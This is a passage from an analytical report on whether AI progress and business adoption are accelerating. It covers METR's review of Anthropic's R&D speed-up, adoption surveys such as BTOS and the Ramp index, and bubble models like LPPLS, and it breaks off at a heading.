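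Mixing different types of date matters more when the trend is this steep. At 29 points a year, dating a model by the end of its training rather than by its release two months later shifts it 4.8 points relative to the trend, nearly as much as the original gap between Mythos Preview and the old trend line.

dprkay raises two broader doubts about the index itself. The error bars are wide enough for a single straight line or a smooth curve to be hiding under the noise. And developers of benchmarks respond to what models can already do, which may push an index built from benchmarks towards straight lines. A bias of that kind would tend to hide a real acceleration, however, not create one.

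### Compute, AI assistance and the causes of the speed-up

The old trend already included steady yearly growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its models, so compute could have steepened the trend only by growing faster than before. METR had data on training compute in each area of Anthropic's work and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

This rules out faster compute growth as the cause of the steeper slope, but it is less conclusive about a jump at Mythos. dprkay points out that Mythos Preview could have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. The difference between the models would then partly reflect how much compute Anthropic gave each one.

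With compute growth ruled out, some other input must have increased, and the obvious candidate is AI itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, then by this guess it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

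Most of that help came from AI assisting human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff told METR of early signs that it might soon.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. They estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

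Estimates differ on how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a 40-fold gain in productivity, while Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.75. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain would multiply it by 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate and by 2.7 on Greenblatt's. Even taken at face value, the polls are compatible with most of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so they do little to narrow it.

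nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, since they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic may just have scaled up its reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

That fits METR's view that non-AI causes mattered in late 2025. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes also favours a non-AI factor, but Anthropic redacted what it was. The late-start theory explains 2026 less well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November, so OpenAI's best score has risen by more than 20 points in the year since GPT-5.2, compared with 15 a year before that. If a late start on reinforcement learning were the only cause, OpenAI should not have sped up again. Two companies and a handful of models are too few to settle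 the matter, but AI assistance at both companies would explain the pattern.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

A speed-up caused by AI could reinforce itself unless something else becomes scarce. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it was not confident in its assessment.

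Outsiders can't examine that assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It withheld key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing the causes would risk giving other companies a roadmap for going faster.

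His argument is reasonable for the methods, but the claims about causes and bottlenecks, which matter most for forecasting, still rest on METR's judgement. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

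METR also said it may have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI focuses on checkable tasks, because it gave too little weight to non-AI causes, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It said it could instead have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had risen further in recent months. The slower growth that Naam found in OpenAI's data on real work gives some support to the concern about checkable tasks.

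The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as "dramatic acceleration", and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to tell whether the company has reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

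### What the public ECI shows

Although the causes are secret, anyone can check roughly how much Anthropic sped up. The table uses Epoch AI's public scores, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (127 points) and ending with Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (174). For each series, it divides the period at two different models:

| Series | Dividing model | Before, points a year | After, points a year | Ratio |
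|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.5 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic's best | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13.5 | 25.1 | 1.9 |
| Best of any company | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 14.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 |
| Best of any company | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 1.3 |

The Anthropic ratios are close to METR's 1.9, even though they are calculated without internal benchmarks or unreleased models. They can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, and they include the step up from Opus to a larger kind of model. But they make it unlikely that the speed-up results from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, its new pace should be compared with the industry's old one, which gives a ratio of 1.7 (24.8 divided by 14.8).

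The evidence is much weaker for the industry as a whole. Moving the dividing line by six weeks, from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, reduces the ratio from 1.5 to 1.3. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, slightly less than the 15.5 it had found for the period up to December 2025. The public frontier showed no sign of a new break at that point.

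The case for a second speedup therefore rests on the newest models, above all Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI judged that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend. Confirming a rise from 14 to about 21 points a year takes roughly a year of monthly releases, so if the industry's faster pace began only with the models of autumn 2026, the public index can't confirm it until autumn 2027.

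## Fitting and testing adoption data

An adoption share cannot pass 100%, so any curve fitted to it must eventually bend, but the height of its ceiling is much less certain. Some firms may never need AI, and the ceiling depends on what counts as use, since fewer firms will ever use AI to produce goods than will use it for any purpose. The ceiling can also move. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models technologies that grow logistically towards ceilings which rise as related technologies develop. The model is theoretical, but the mechanism is plausible for AI. For example, accounting software with built-in AI could spread AI use to firms that would never buy a chatbot subscription.

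### The Bass model

The standard curve for adoption comes from a 1969 paper by Frank Bass. It assumes that people adopt a product either because of outside influence, such as advertising, or because they imitate earlier adopters. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the model and its many extensions. With F as the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, the model is

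dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here p is the strength of outside influence and q the strength of imitation. Multiplying F by a ceiling M gives the share of all firms that have adopted. If p were zero, the first equation would describe a logistic curve.

Here is a run with M = 40%, p = 0.02 and q = 0.5 per year. The last two columns give the rate of new adoption from each source, in percentage points a year.

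| Year | Share of firms | From outside influence | From imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 18.2% | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 28.3% | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35.0% | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 38.1% | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Adoption is fastest at ln(q/p)/(p + q), or 6.2 years, when 19% of firms have adopted. As with the logistic curve, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. A Bass curve with M = 80%, p = 0.01 and q = 0.45 stays within 0.3 percentage points of this curve for five years, but reaches 68% in year 12.

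The Bass model counts everyone who has ever adopted, so its total can never fall, but most AI data count current users. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* distinguishes adopters, who have paid for AI at least once, from users, who pay for it in the period in question. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which users can quit. If they quit at a rate of 10% a year in the run above, current use levels off at 32% instead of 40%, because as many users then leave as join.

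### A Bass forecast that missed by 47%

The Bass model can forecast badly when adoption is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to 33 quarters of household solar panel installations in Austin, Texas, up to early 2012. They then forecast the number of new adopters in each of the next five quarters, with an average error of 47%.

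They blame the early stage of the data, which had not yet formed an S-shape. Their estimates, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.0464 per quarter, support this explanation. With these values, adoption peaks about 96 quarters after the start, and the fitted curve had reached only 4% of its ceiling when the data ended.

Their own model, which simulates each household's decision using costs, rebates and the number of neighbours with panels, missed by 16%. That comparison somewhat favours their model, because they chose this version from several partly by its errors on the same five quarters. New adopters per quarter are also harder to predict than the cumulative total. Still, more than eight years of data weren't enough for a usable Bass forecast, and the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey, the BTOS, has included questions about AI only since September 2023.

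### The large-firm dip of summer 2025

In the summer of 2025, the share of large US firms using AI appeared to fall. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported that the BTOS figure for firms with more than 250 employees had dropped from a peak just below 14% to 12%. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the data were starting to show a slowdown at large companies. Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, concluded from Apollo's chart that trillions in AI investment should probably be reconsidered.

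Few large firms answer the survey. Allen puts the average at about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, of which 2.2%, or about 440, came from firms with at least 250 employees. If the summer surveys were similar, a share near 13% has a standard error of √(0.13 × 0.87/440), or 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two surveys has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is larger than a 2-point drop. Even if the true share did not change, two surveys would differ by at least 2 points 38% of the time.

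Picking out the peak makes the problem worse, because the highest and lowest of the 13 surveys would typically be about 5 points apart even if the true share had stayed at 13% for half a year.

Analysts often smooth such data with a moving average. If the 14% and 12% were each an average of six surveys, with no survey in both, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.9 points, and the chance of a gap this large to 3%. That would be decent evidence if the BTOS reported only one group, but it reports seven size classes. The chance that at least one of seven independent groups shows such a gap is about 20%. The BTOS also reports by sector and by state, which gives more chances to find a decline.

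Moving averages also make a decline look more persistent than it is. Neighbouring six-survey averages share five surveys, so they have a correlation of 0.83 even if the surveys are independent. One unusually low survey pulls down six averages in a row, covering 12 weeks, which can look like repeated confirmation of a decline.

A change of sample could also have caused the decline. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau replaces its whole sample every year, and a new one began on 14 July 2025, so surveys before and after that date went to different firms. If the new sample happened to include fewer AI users, the one-time drop would appear as a gradual decline in a six-survey average.

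The real errors are probably larger than these formulas give. ITPro reported that the share for all firms went from 8.8% to 9.7% in two weeks. With 20,000 responses to each survey, that increase is three standard errors, yet actual adoption was rising by only about 0.15 percentage points every two weeks. The Census Bureau's published standard errors are better than the simple formula's, but the Bureau estimates them from only ten groups of responses, so they are uncertain by about a quarter.

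There may still have been a brief slowdown, but large firms were not abandoning AI. Allen found slower growth in the second quarter of 2025 for firms overall and in all of the note's five large industries except finance. But the overall share of firms using AI reached a new high of 10% in September. The Census Bureau later found that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

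### Plateaus in the Ramp AI Index

The Ramp AI Index, which measures the share of firms that pay for AI, also seemed to level off in 2025. Mousicos (2025), in *New Research Reveals Corporate AI Adoption May Be Leveling Off*, reported that it was flat at 41% in May after ten months of growth. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put it at 44.8% in October, up 0.9 points in a month. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put it at 45% the next month.

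Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, declined to call that the end of the boom. He argued that adoption would pick up again if models improved or other firms copied early adopters' best uses. In December the index rose 1.6 points to 46.6%, the largest monthly gain since mid-2025, according to a press story reposted on 1001rss. By March 2026 it had reached 50.4%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). From the supposed plateau of May 2025 to March 2026, the index gained an average of 0.94 points a month.

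Seven monthly changes reported between May 2025 and October 2026 were roughly 0, 0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 points. They vary by about half a point around their mean. If the normal gain is one point a month and the months are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a complete stop requires about three months of data. The same chance of detecting a fall to half the normal pace requires about ten months, so one flat month is weak evidence of either.

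Revisions can also produce a false plateau when an analyst compares figures from different versions of an index. TechInformed reported 56% for July 2026, from Ramp's summer report, and the index later stood at 55.9% for September. Comparing those two figures would suggest that adoption had stopped growing, but the gains Ramp reported for August and September put July at about 54.9% in the later data.

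Ramp also changed its method in June 2026 to capture more business spending on AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gave OpenAI's share of businesses as 32.3% in April. The new method put it at 39.5% in a month that Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* described as essentially flat for OpenAI, so nearly all of the 7-point increase is a level shift caused by the change in method.

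The set of firms in Ramp's data also changed, growing from about 30,000 in mid-2025 to more than 85,000 by autumn 2026. If newer customers use AI more than older ones, the index rises even when no firm changes its behaviour. Tracking only the firms present throughout would show how much this affects the index.

### The Census question change

In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, not just in producing goods or services. The measured share of firms using AI rose from 10% in September to 17.3%, according to EIG, a US think tank. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats the change as a natural experiment and attributes the increase to uses the old question had missed, such as marketing and administration.

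With about 20,000 responses to each survey, the jump is about 21 standard errors, so any break test will detect a surge. The series did change, but the test can't distinguish a change in the firms from a change in the question.

The usual correction is a dummy variable, D, which is 0 before the change and 1 after it:

y = a + bt + δD + cD(t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the change, δ is the jump and c is the change in slope. Take six values of the BTOS share: 4.6% at the start of 2024, 6.3% at its end, 10.0% in late September 2025, 17.3% in late November 2025, 19.8% in early May 2026 and 25% in mid-November 2026. (The last comes from a Goldman Sachs report of 1 December, so its survey date is approximate.) Four ways of fitting them give very different results:

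| Fit | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Jump, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 7.4 | 7.4 | none allowed |
| Two joined lines | 5.2 | 12.0 | none allowed |
| One slope with a dummy | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Two slopes with a dummy | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Fitting joined lines counts part of the jump as extra slope, giving an estimate that adoption now grows by 12 points a year. Allowing for the jump reduces the estimate to 7.8 points. Six values are enough to show the method but not to estimate the slopes precisely, so a real analysis should use every survey.

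A dummy variable removes the jump, but the old slope still measures growth in a narrower kind of use. To compare the slopes, an analyst has to splice the series by converting the old values to the new scale. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* reports that the old-wording series rose by 4.4 points a year in its final stretch. Extending that trend to late November gives about 10.6%, so the new question added 6.7 points, or multiplied the share by 1.63.

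If we add 6.7 points to every old value, the old slope stays at 4.4, and the slope of 7.8 since the question changed looks like a large acceleration. If we multiply by 1.63 instead, the old slope becomes 7.2, and growth has hardly changed. Relative growth has slowed, from 68% in the year ending September 2025 to about 45% in the year after the change.

The industry data don't show which splice is right. Allen reports that the new question raised the share by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. Neither the difference nor the ratio is constant across the two industries, but the difference varies less. That slightly favours adding a constant, which implies an acceleration, but comparing industries at one date is a poor guide to how the conversion would have changed over time.

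Using a ratio from elsewhere is worse. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculated that applying this ratio to the US would put the share using AI for any purpose at 45% in October 2025, far above the 17% measured with the new question.

A government shutdown stopped the survey from 6 October to 16 November, and the new wording began the next day. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it would end the record of growth since 2023. Kharazian supported it because back-office work is real use. Both positions are reasonable, but the best solution would have been to put both questions to comparable firms at the same time for a period, which would have met most of the economist's objection.

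### Where the BTOS stands now

The BTOS share rose at about 5.6 points a year from late November 2025 to early May 2026. It has risen at about 9.6 points a year since then, based on the Goldman Sachs figure of 25% reported by IBTimes UK. The increase since May is far larger than sampling error.

But the sample changed again after 26 July 2026, in the middle of the apparent speed-up. Adding a dummy variable for each new sample would show how much of the increase appeared when the sample changed. Poleg's own estimate has the same weakness, because the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024, less than two weeks after a new sample began. Poleg chose the date from the data and calls the break exploratory.

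The survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which gives a simple forecast to compare with any fitted curve. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be, and Allen found that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. Around the turn of 2026, the expected share was 22%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and actual use in early May was 19.8%. The latest expected share is 28.2%, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). This includes firms that already use AI, so it implies a rise of about 3 points in half a year.

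### Why surveys disagree

At the end of 2025, estimates of US adoption ranged from 18% to 78%:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms using AI | 18% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Workforce at firms using AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp AI Index | Ramp's business customers paying for AI | 47% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workforce at firms using language models | 54% |
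| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workforce at firms using any AI | 78% |

Allen attributed a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size. In the second row, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting the BTOS by employment raises its estimate by only 14 points, so the other 46 points of the gap must come from something else.

One possible reason the surveys' estimates differ is who answers them. The Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives, who may know more about their firms' use of AI or feel pressure to report it. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know. Even if all of their firms used AI, the unweighted share of firms using it would rise only to about 29%.

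The wording of the questions probably matters more. The BTOS has one general question, which respondents may take to mean substantial use. The European survey lists eight technologies, which reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget. The St. Louis Fed notes that rates were also higher in special BTOS supplements with longer lists.

A wider definition of adoption can bring the share close to 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption at 88% of surveyed organisations. A series at that level has little room left to grow, and its flattening would not be evidence of how much those organisations use AI.

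The surveys also differ on timing. Growth in the BTOS slowed in the second quarter of 2025. The worker survey had its strongest quarter on record in the three months to November 2025, while Ramp's index was flat that November. If demand for AI had really stalled, several series should have slowed at about the same time.

### Share, intensity and revenue

A firm counts once in an adoption share, whether it buys one chatbot subscription or runs coding agents all day. In mid-2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI, the top 10% spent $611 and the top 1% spent $7,449. If a firm in the top 1% doubled its spending, it would add as much revenue as 655 new median customers of the same size, but the adoption share wouldn't change.

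Ramp now also tracks spending per employee, which is useful because the share of businesses using AI is a poor guide to revenue. Ramp gave a weaker reason, that the share was rapidly approaching 100%. Its own index was at 56.8% in October 2026, and at one percentage point a month it would take another three and a half years to reach 100%.

AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of customers. By Todd's figures, total revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, while Ramp's adoption share less than doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026. If Ramp's customers are typical, spending per customer must have more than doubled, though the comparison is rough because revenue also includes consumer subscriptions and sales abroad. Unlike adoption share, spending isn't capped at 100%, so an analyst can fit a log-linear trend to it, as with time horizons.

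Intensity of use doesn't always grow faster than the share of people using AI. In the worker survey, 12% used generative AI daily in November 2025. That share had grown by 32% in a year, and the share using it at all had grown by 31%. About three in ten users were daily users in both years, so the growth in daily use came from more people using AI rather than from users using it more often. Frequency of use doesn't measure how much work each user hands to AI.

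Revenue also depends on price. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the effective price of a million tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, fell 41% from its March peak to $0.68. Buyers would have to use 69% more tokens to keep revenue constant, so revenue could fall even while use grows rapidly.

The same letter reported that spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August 2026, from $7,976 to $7,205. Kharazian mentions summer holidays as one possible cause, but late data may explain more of the fall. Ramp first put July's figure at about $7,400, then raised it by about 8% as more transactions arrived. If August's figure rises by the same percentage, the fall would shrink to 2.6%.

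## Log-periodic models and comparisons with asset prices

Some models of stock-market bubbles are meant to predict when a steep rise will end. The best known is the log-periodic power law singularity model (LPPLS), which the physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues developed for asset prices in the 1990s. AI capability and adoption have also risen steeply, but the LPPLS formula follows from assumptions about how traders behave, so whether it applies to AI depends on whether similar assumptions hold there.

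### From imitation to a critical date

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, describe how a bubble begins with a good story, such as a new technology. Early buyers push the price up, the rise attracts more buyers, and their demand pushes the price up further. Eventually the market becomes so fragile that a small shock can bring it down. The LPPLS model gives the expected logarithm of the price p during such a bubble:

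ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | The critical date, when the bubble is most likely to end |
| A | The log price at t_c, if the bubble lasts that long |
| B | The size of the rise still to come; negative, because the price is below its final level |
| m | How abruptly growth speeds up; at m = 1 it doesn't speed up at all |
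| C | The size of the oscillations |
| ω | How quickly the oscillations follow each other |
| φ | The point in the cycle at which they start |

The derivation starts with imitation. Each trader is either a bull or a bear and tends to copy the traders they know, with some random variation. When imitation is weak, opinions mostly cancel out. As it approaches a critical strength, a small disturbance can tip nearly everyone to the same side, and if that side is selling, the market crashes. The model assumes that imitation strengthens steadily until t_c, and that the risk of a crash rises with it:

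h(t) = α(t_c − t)^(m − 1)

Here h is the chance of a crash per day, given that none has happened yet, and α sets the size of h. When m is below 1, h rises without limit as t_c approaches. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) points out that the model's inventors did not justify these assumptions about imitation and risk.

Holders must be paid for the risk of a crash. If a crash would wipe out a fraction k of the price, the expected loss is k × h(t) per day, so the price must rise at that rate for as long as no crash comes. If traders expected it to rise faster, they would buy now and bid up today's price, and if they expected it to rise more slowly, they would sell. Under this no-arbitrage condition, the price grows faster as the risk of a crash rises.

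For example, suppose a crash would take 25% off the price, m is 0.5 and α is 0.02. The risk of a crash is 0.1% a day 400 days before t_c, 0.2% a day at 100 days and 1% a day at four days. The price must then grow by 0.025%, 0.05% and 0.25% a day. Adding up this growth gives the first two terms of the formula, with B = −kα/m. Over the 400 days the chance of a crash is 55%, so even if the model is right, the bubble has a 45% chance of reaching t_c without one.

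The oscillations require one more assumption, about who copies whom. In one version, the network begins with two linked traders. The link is replaced with a diamond of four links and two new traders, and the same replacement is repeated for each new link. The resulting network looks the same only at certain magnifications, and the risk of a crash on it rises in waves. The waves are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left, and at ω = 9 each one takes about half as long as the one before. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble*, also mention competition between traders who follow the crowd and investors who care about an asset's underlying value.

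### Calibration and filters

Fitting all seven parameters together is hard because many combinations fit almost equally well. The standard method rewrites the cosine as a sum of a cosine and a sine, which replaces C and φ with two linear coefficients. For any trial values of t_c, m and ω, a linear regression then gives the other four parameters, so the search covers only three. Analysts repeat the fit for many start and end dates and report the spread of the t_c estimates.

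They also discard fits that fail a set of filters. Shu and Zhu used these:

- m is between 0.1 and 0.9, so that growth accelerates but the price stays finite at t_c.
- ω is between 6 and 13. Slower waves would blend into the trend, and faster ones would fit noise.
- t_c comes after the data end, by no more than a third of the length of the data, because predictions get worse further out.
- m|B| is at least ω|C|, which keeps the risk of a crash from becoming negative.
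- The data contain at least 2.5 half-waves, to separate real oscillations from noise.

With these settings, the last filter never rejects a fit that passes the others. If t_c is at most a third of the data's length past the last observation, the time remaining until t_c shrinks at least fourfold over the data, which gives at least 2.6 half-waves even at ω = 6.

Shu and Zhu applied the method to two Chinese share indices that peaked on 12 June 2015 and lost more than 40% by late August. They concluded that the method could have predicted the date two months ahead. But they picked this episode knowing how it had ended, so a forecast published in advance would be a better test.

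### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich ran such a test. It scanned thousands of financial series, wrote down its forecasts and published only a digital fingerprint of each document. Six months later it released the documents so that anyone could check them against the fingerprints, which meant the group could neither change a forecast nor hide a failure. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) reported the first four results. For each bubble, the table gives the period in which the group forecast a 60% chance of it ending.

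| Asset | Forecast window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares (Ibovespa) | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stalled in the window; an 11% fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, then prices recovered |

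Sornette and colleagues counted their forecasts for Brazilian shares and gold as successes and their cotton forecast as unclear. They accepted that the bond bubble had ended before they published. The bond forecast also had the weakest support of the three made in November, since only 11 of the 619 time windows they tried showed a bubble, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazilian shares.

The sealed forecasts rule out cherry-picking, but the group had not defined a success beforehand. It accepted any "change of regime", which could be a crash, a correction or just slower growth. The bond index's growth, for example, slowed from 20% a year to 9%. Falls of 11% to 13% are also common in such markets, and cotton had seen similar falls in the previous year. Without knowing how often a randomly chosen window would contain such an event, we can't tell whether two successes out of four is better than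 chance.

A larger round in November 2010 had the same problem. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified bubbles in 27 assets and gave dates for 25. They scored the dates on a scale they called somewhat subjective. Most received the top score, while those for Starbucks, United Rentals and Taiwan's main share index were among those that received the lowest. At least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data point. Many markets fell together that week, so the successes are much closer to one correct call than to a dozen or more independent ones.

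### What the critics found

In 1999, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit wrote in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that there was strong evidence against chance as the source of the oscillations before crashes. The economist James Feigenbaum disagreed. If the oscillations are part of the price's expected path, they should also appear in its daily changes, so in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* he looked for them in the daily changes of the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987.

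For January 1980 to September 1987, only one of 20 simulated random walks produced oscillations as strong as those in the real data. With data ending in June 1986, five of 20 did, so the evidence for oscillations largely disappeared. The best fit to the shorter series predicted a crash on 19 June 1986, two weeks after the data ended and 16 months too early. Twenty simulations give only rough probabilities, but a pattern that supposedly builds over seven years should not depend so much on the last year of data.

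Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001) that nobody should expect a prediction so far ahead, and that their forecasts used data ending within a few months of the critical date. They also argued that the oscillations help the fit "lock in" on that date. Feigenbaum pointed out in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that the shorter series still covered most of the supposed build-up. Sornette and Johansen's reply is a reasonable defence of short-range forecasts but a less convincing one of the theory, under which the oscillations should be present throughout.

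Feigenbaum also fitted a nine-parameter extension of the formula to the months before a dip of only 0.84% in December 1985, and got an R-squared of 0.94. A close fit therefore proves little, although the standard filters would have rejected this one because its exponent was 3.5, above the limit of 0.9.

A little noise can also move the estimated critical date a long way, because changing t_c together with ω and φ hardly affects how well the curve fits. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) call this problem sloppiness in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*. To measure it, they generated 1,000 artificial series from the formula, with noise like that of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. The average estimate across all 1,000 was correct from about 60 trading days before the end. But a forecaster has only one series, and the typical error for a single series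 was half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95% interval therefore ran from that day to 120 days ahead.

This was a favourable case, because the formula was exactly right and it fits the 1987 crash better than it fits other crashes. When Brée and colleagues dropped the oscillations and fitted real prices with the smooth curve alone, their estimate of the critical date was only slightly less precise. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the oscillations pin down the date.

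The economics behind the formula imply that the expected price should never fall during a bubble, because the risk of a crash can't be negative. Brée and Joseph found that the fitted curve did fall at times in 18 of 30 published cases. Later work ruled out such fits with the filter on m|B|, but the forecasts were poor. In a study they cite of the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, a crash followed within a year of 229 windows, and a version with this filter gave a warning in only 65 of them. Brée and Joseph also tested 11 crashes of the Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008, and only seven had fitted parameters in the ranges that supposedly signal a crash.

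### Explosive-root tests

Economists have a simpler alternative, which the econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed. It asks whether a series feeds on its own growth and doesn't try to predict a date. The regression is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + recent changes in y + error

If β is zero, the series is a random walk, and if β is negative, the series tends to return to its average. If β is positive, deviations grow. At β = 0.05, for instance, a deviation doubles in about 14 periods. The test is for evidence that β is above zero.

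A bubble usually fills only part of a series, so the analyst repeats the regression over many stretches of data and takes the largest test statistic. The basic version (SADF) always starts at the first observation and varies the end. The generalised version (GSADF) also varies the start, so it can find a second bubble after an earlier one has burst. As with a search for a break date, the largest of many statistics needs a higher threshold than a single one. Phillips, Shi and Yu found that the statistic for the S&P 500 typically starts to climb two to three months before a bubble collapses, according to *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Cao, Shao and colleagues, 2025).

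For time horizons, the test has to use logarithms, as the break tests do. A positive β then means that the growth rate is rising, so this is another test for faster-than-exponential growth. It needs a longer and more regular series than the AI frontier provides.

Rapid growth in a company's profits can make its share price explosive without any bubble, so analysts often apply the test to the ratio of price to earnings or sales instead of to the price itself.

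### A 2026 study of a possible AI bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, reviewed all these methods and asked whether AI was in a financial bubble as of May 2026. They concluded that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw these dynamics in very highly valued private developers of large models, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data centres. They considered the leading chip companies better supported because of their large revenues and high margins.

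Wang and Chen based this conclusion on company revenues, productivity studies, investment figures and comparisons with earlier booms. They did not base it on an LPPLS fit or an explosive-root test, but they proposed a design for a study that would apply these tests separately to each layer of the industry, and to valuation ratios as well as prices. Their conclusion may well be right, but it is not evidence that AI share prices follow a log-periodic path, and it doesn't address whether AI capability will level off.

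The design also includes a newer version of the model from Cao and colleagues, which adds measures of media attention and sentiment and uses machine learning to produce a bubble score. In a backtest on US shares from 2018 to 2024, a trading strategy based on it returned 34% a year. As with the Chinese crash of 2015, the outcomes were already known, so this is weaker evidence than a sealed forecast would be.

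### Do the premises hold for AI?

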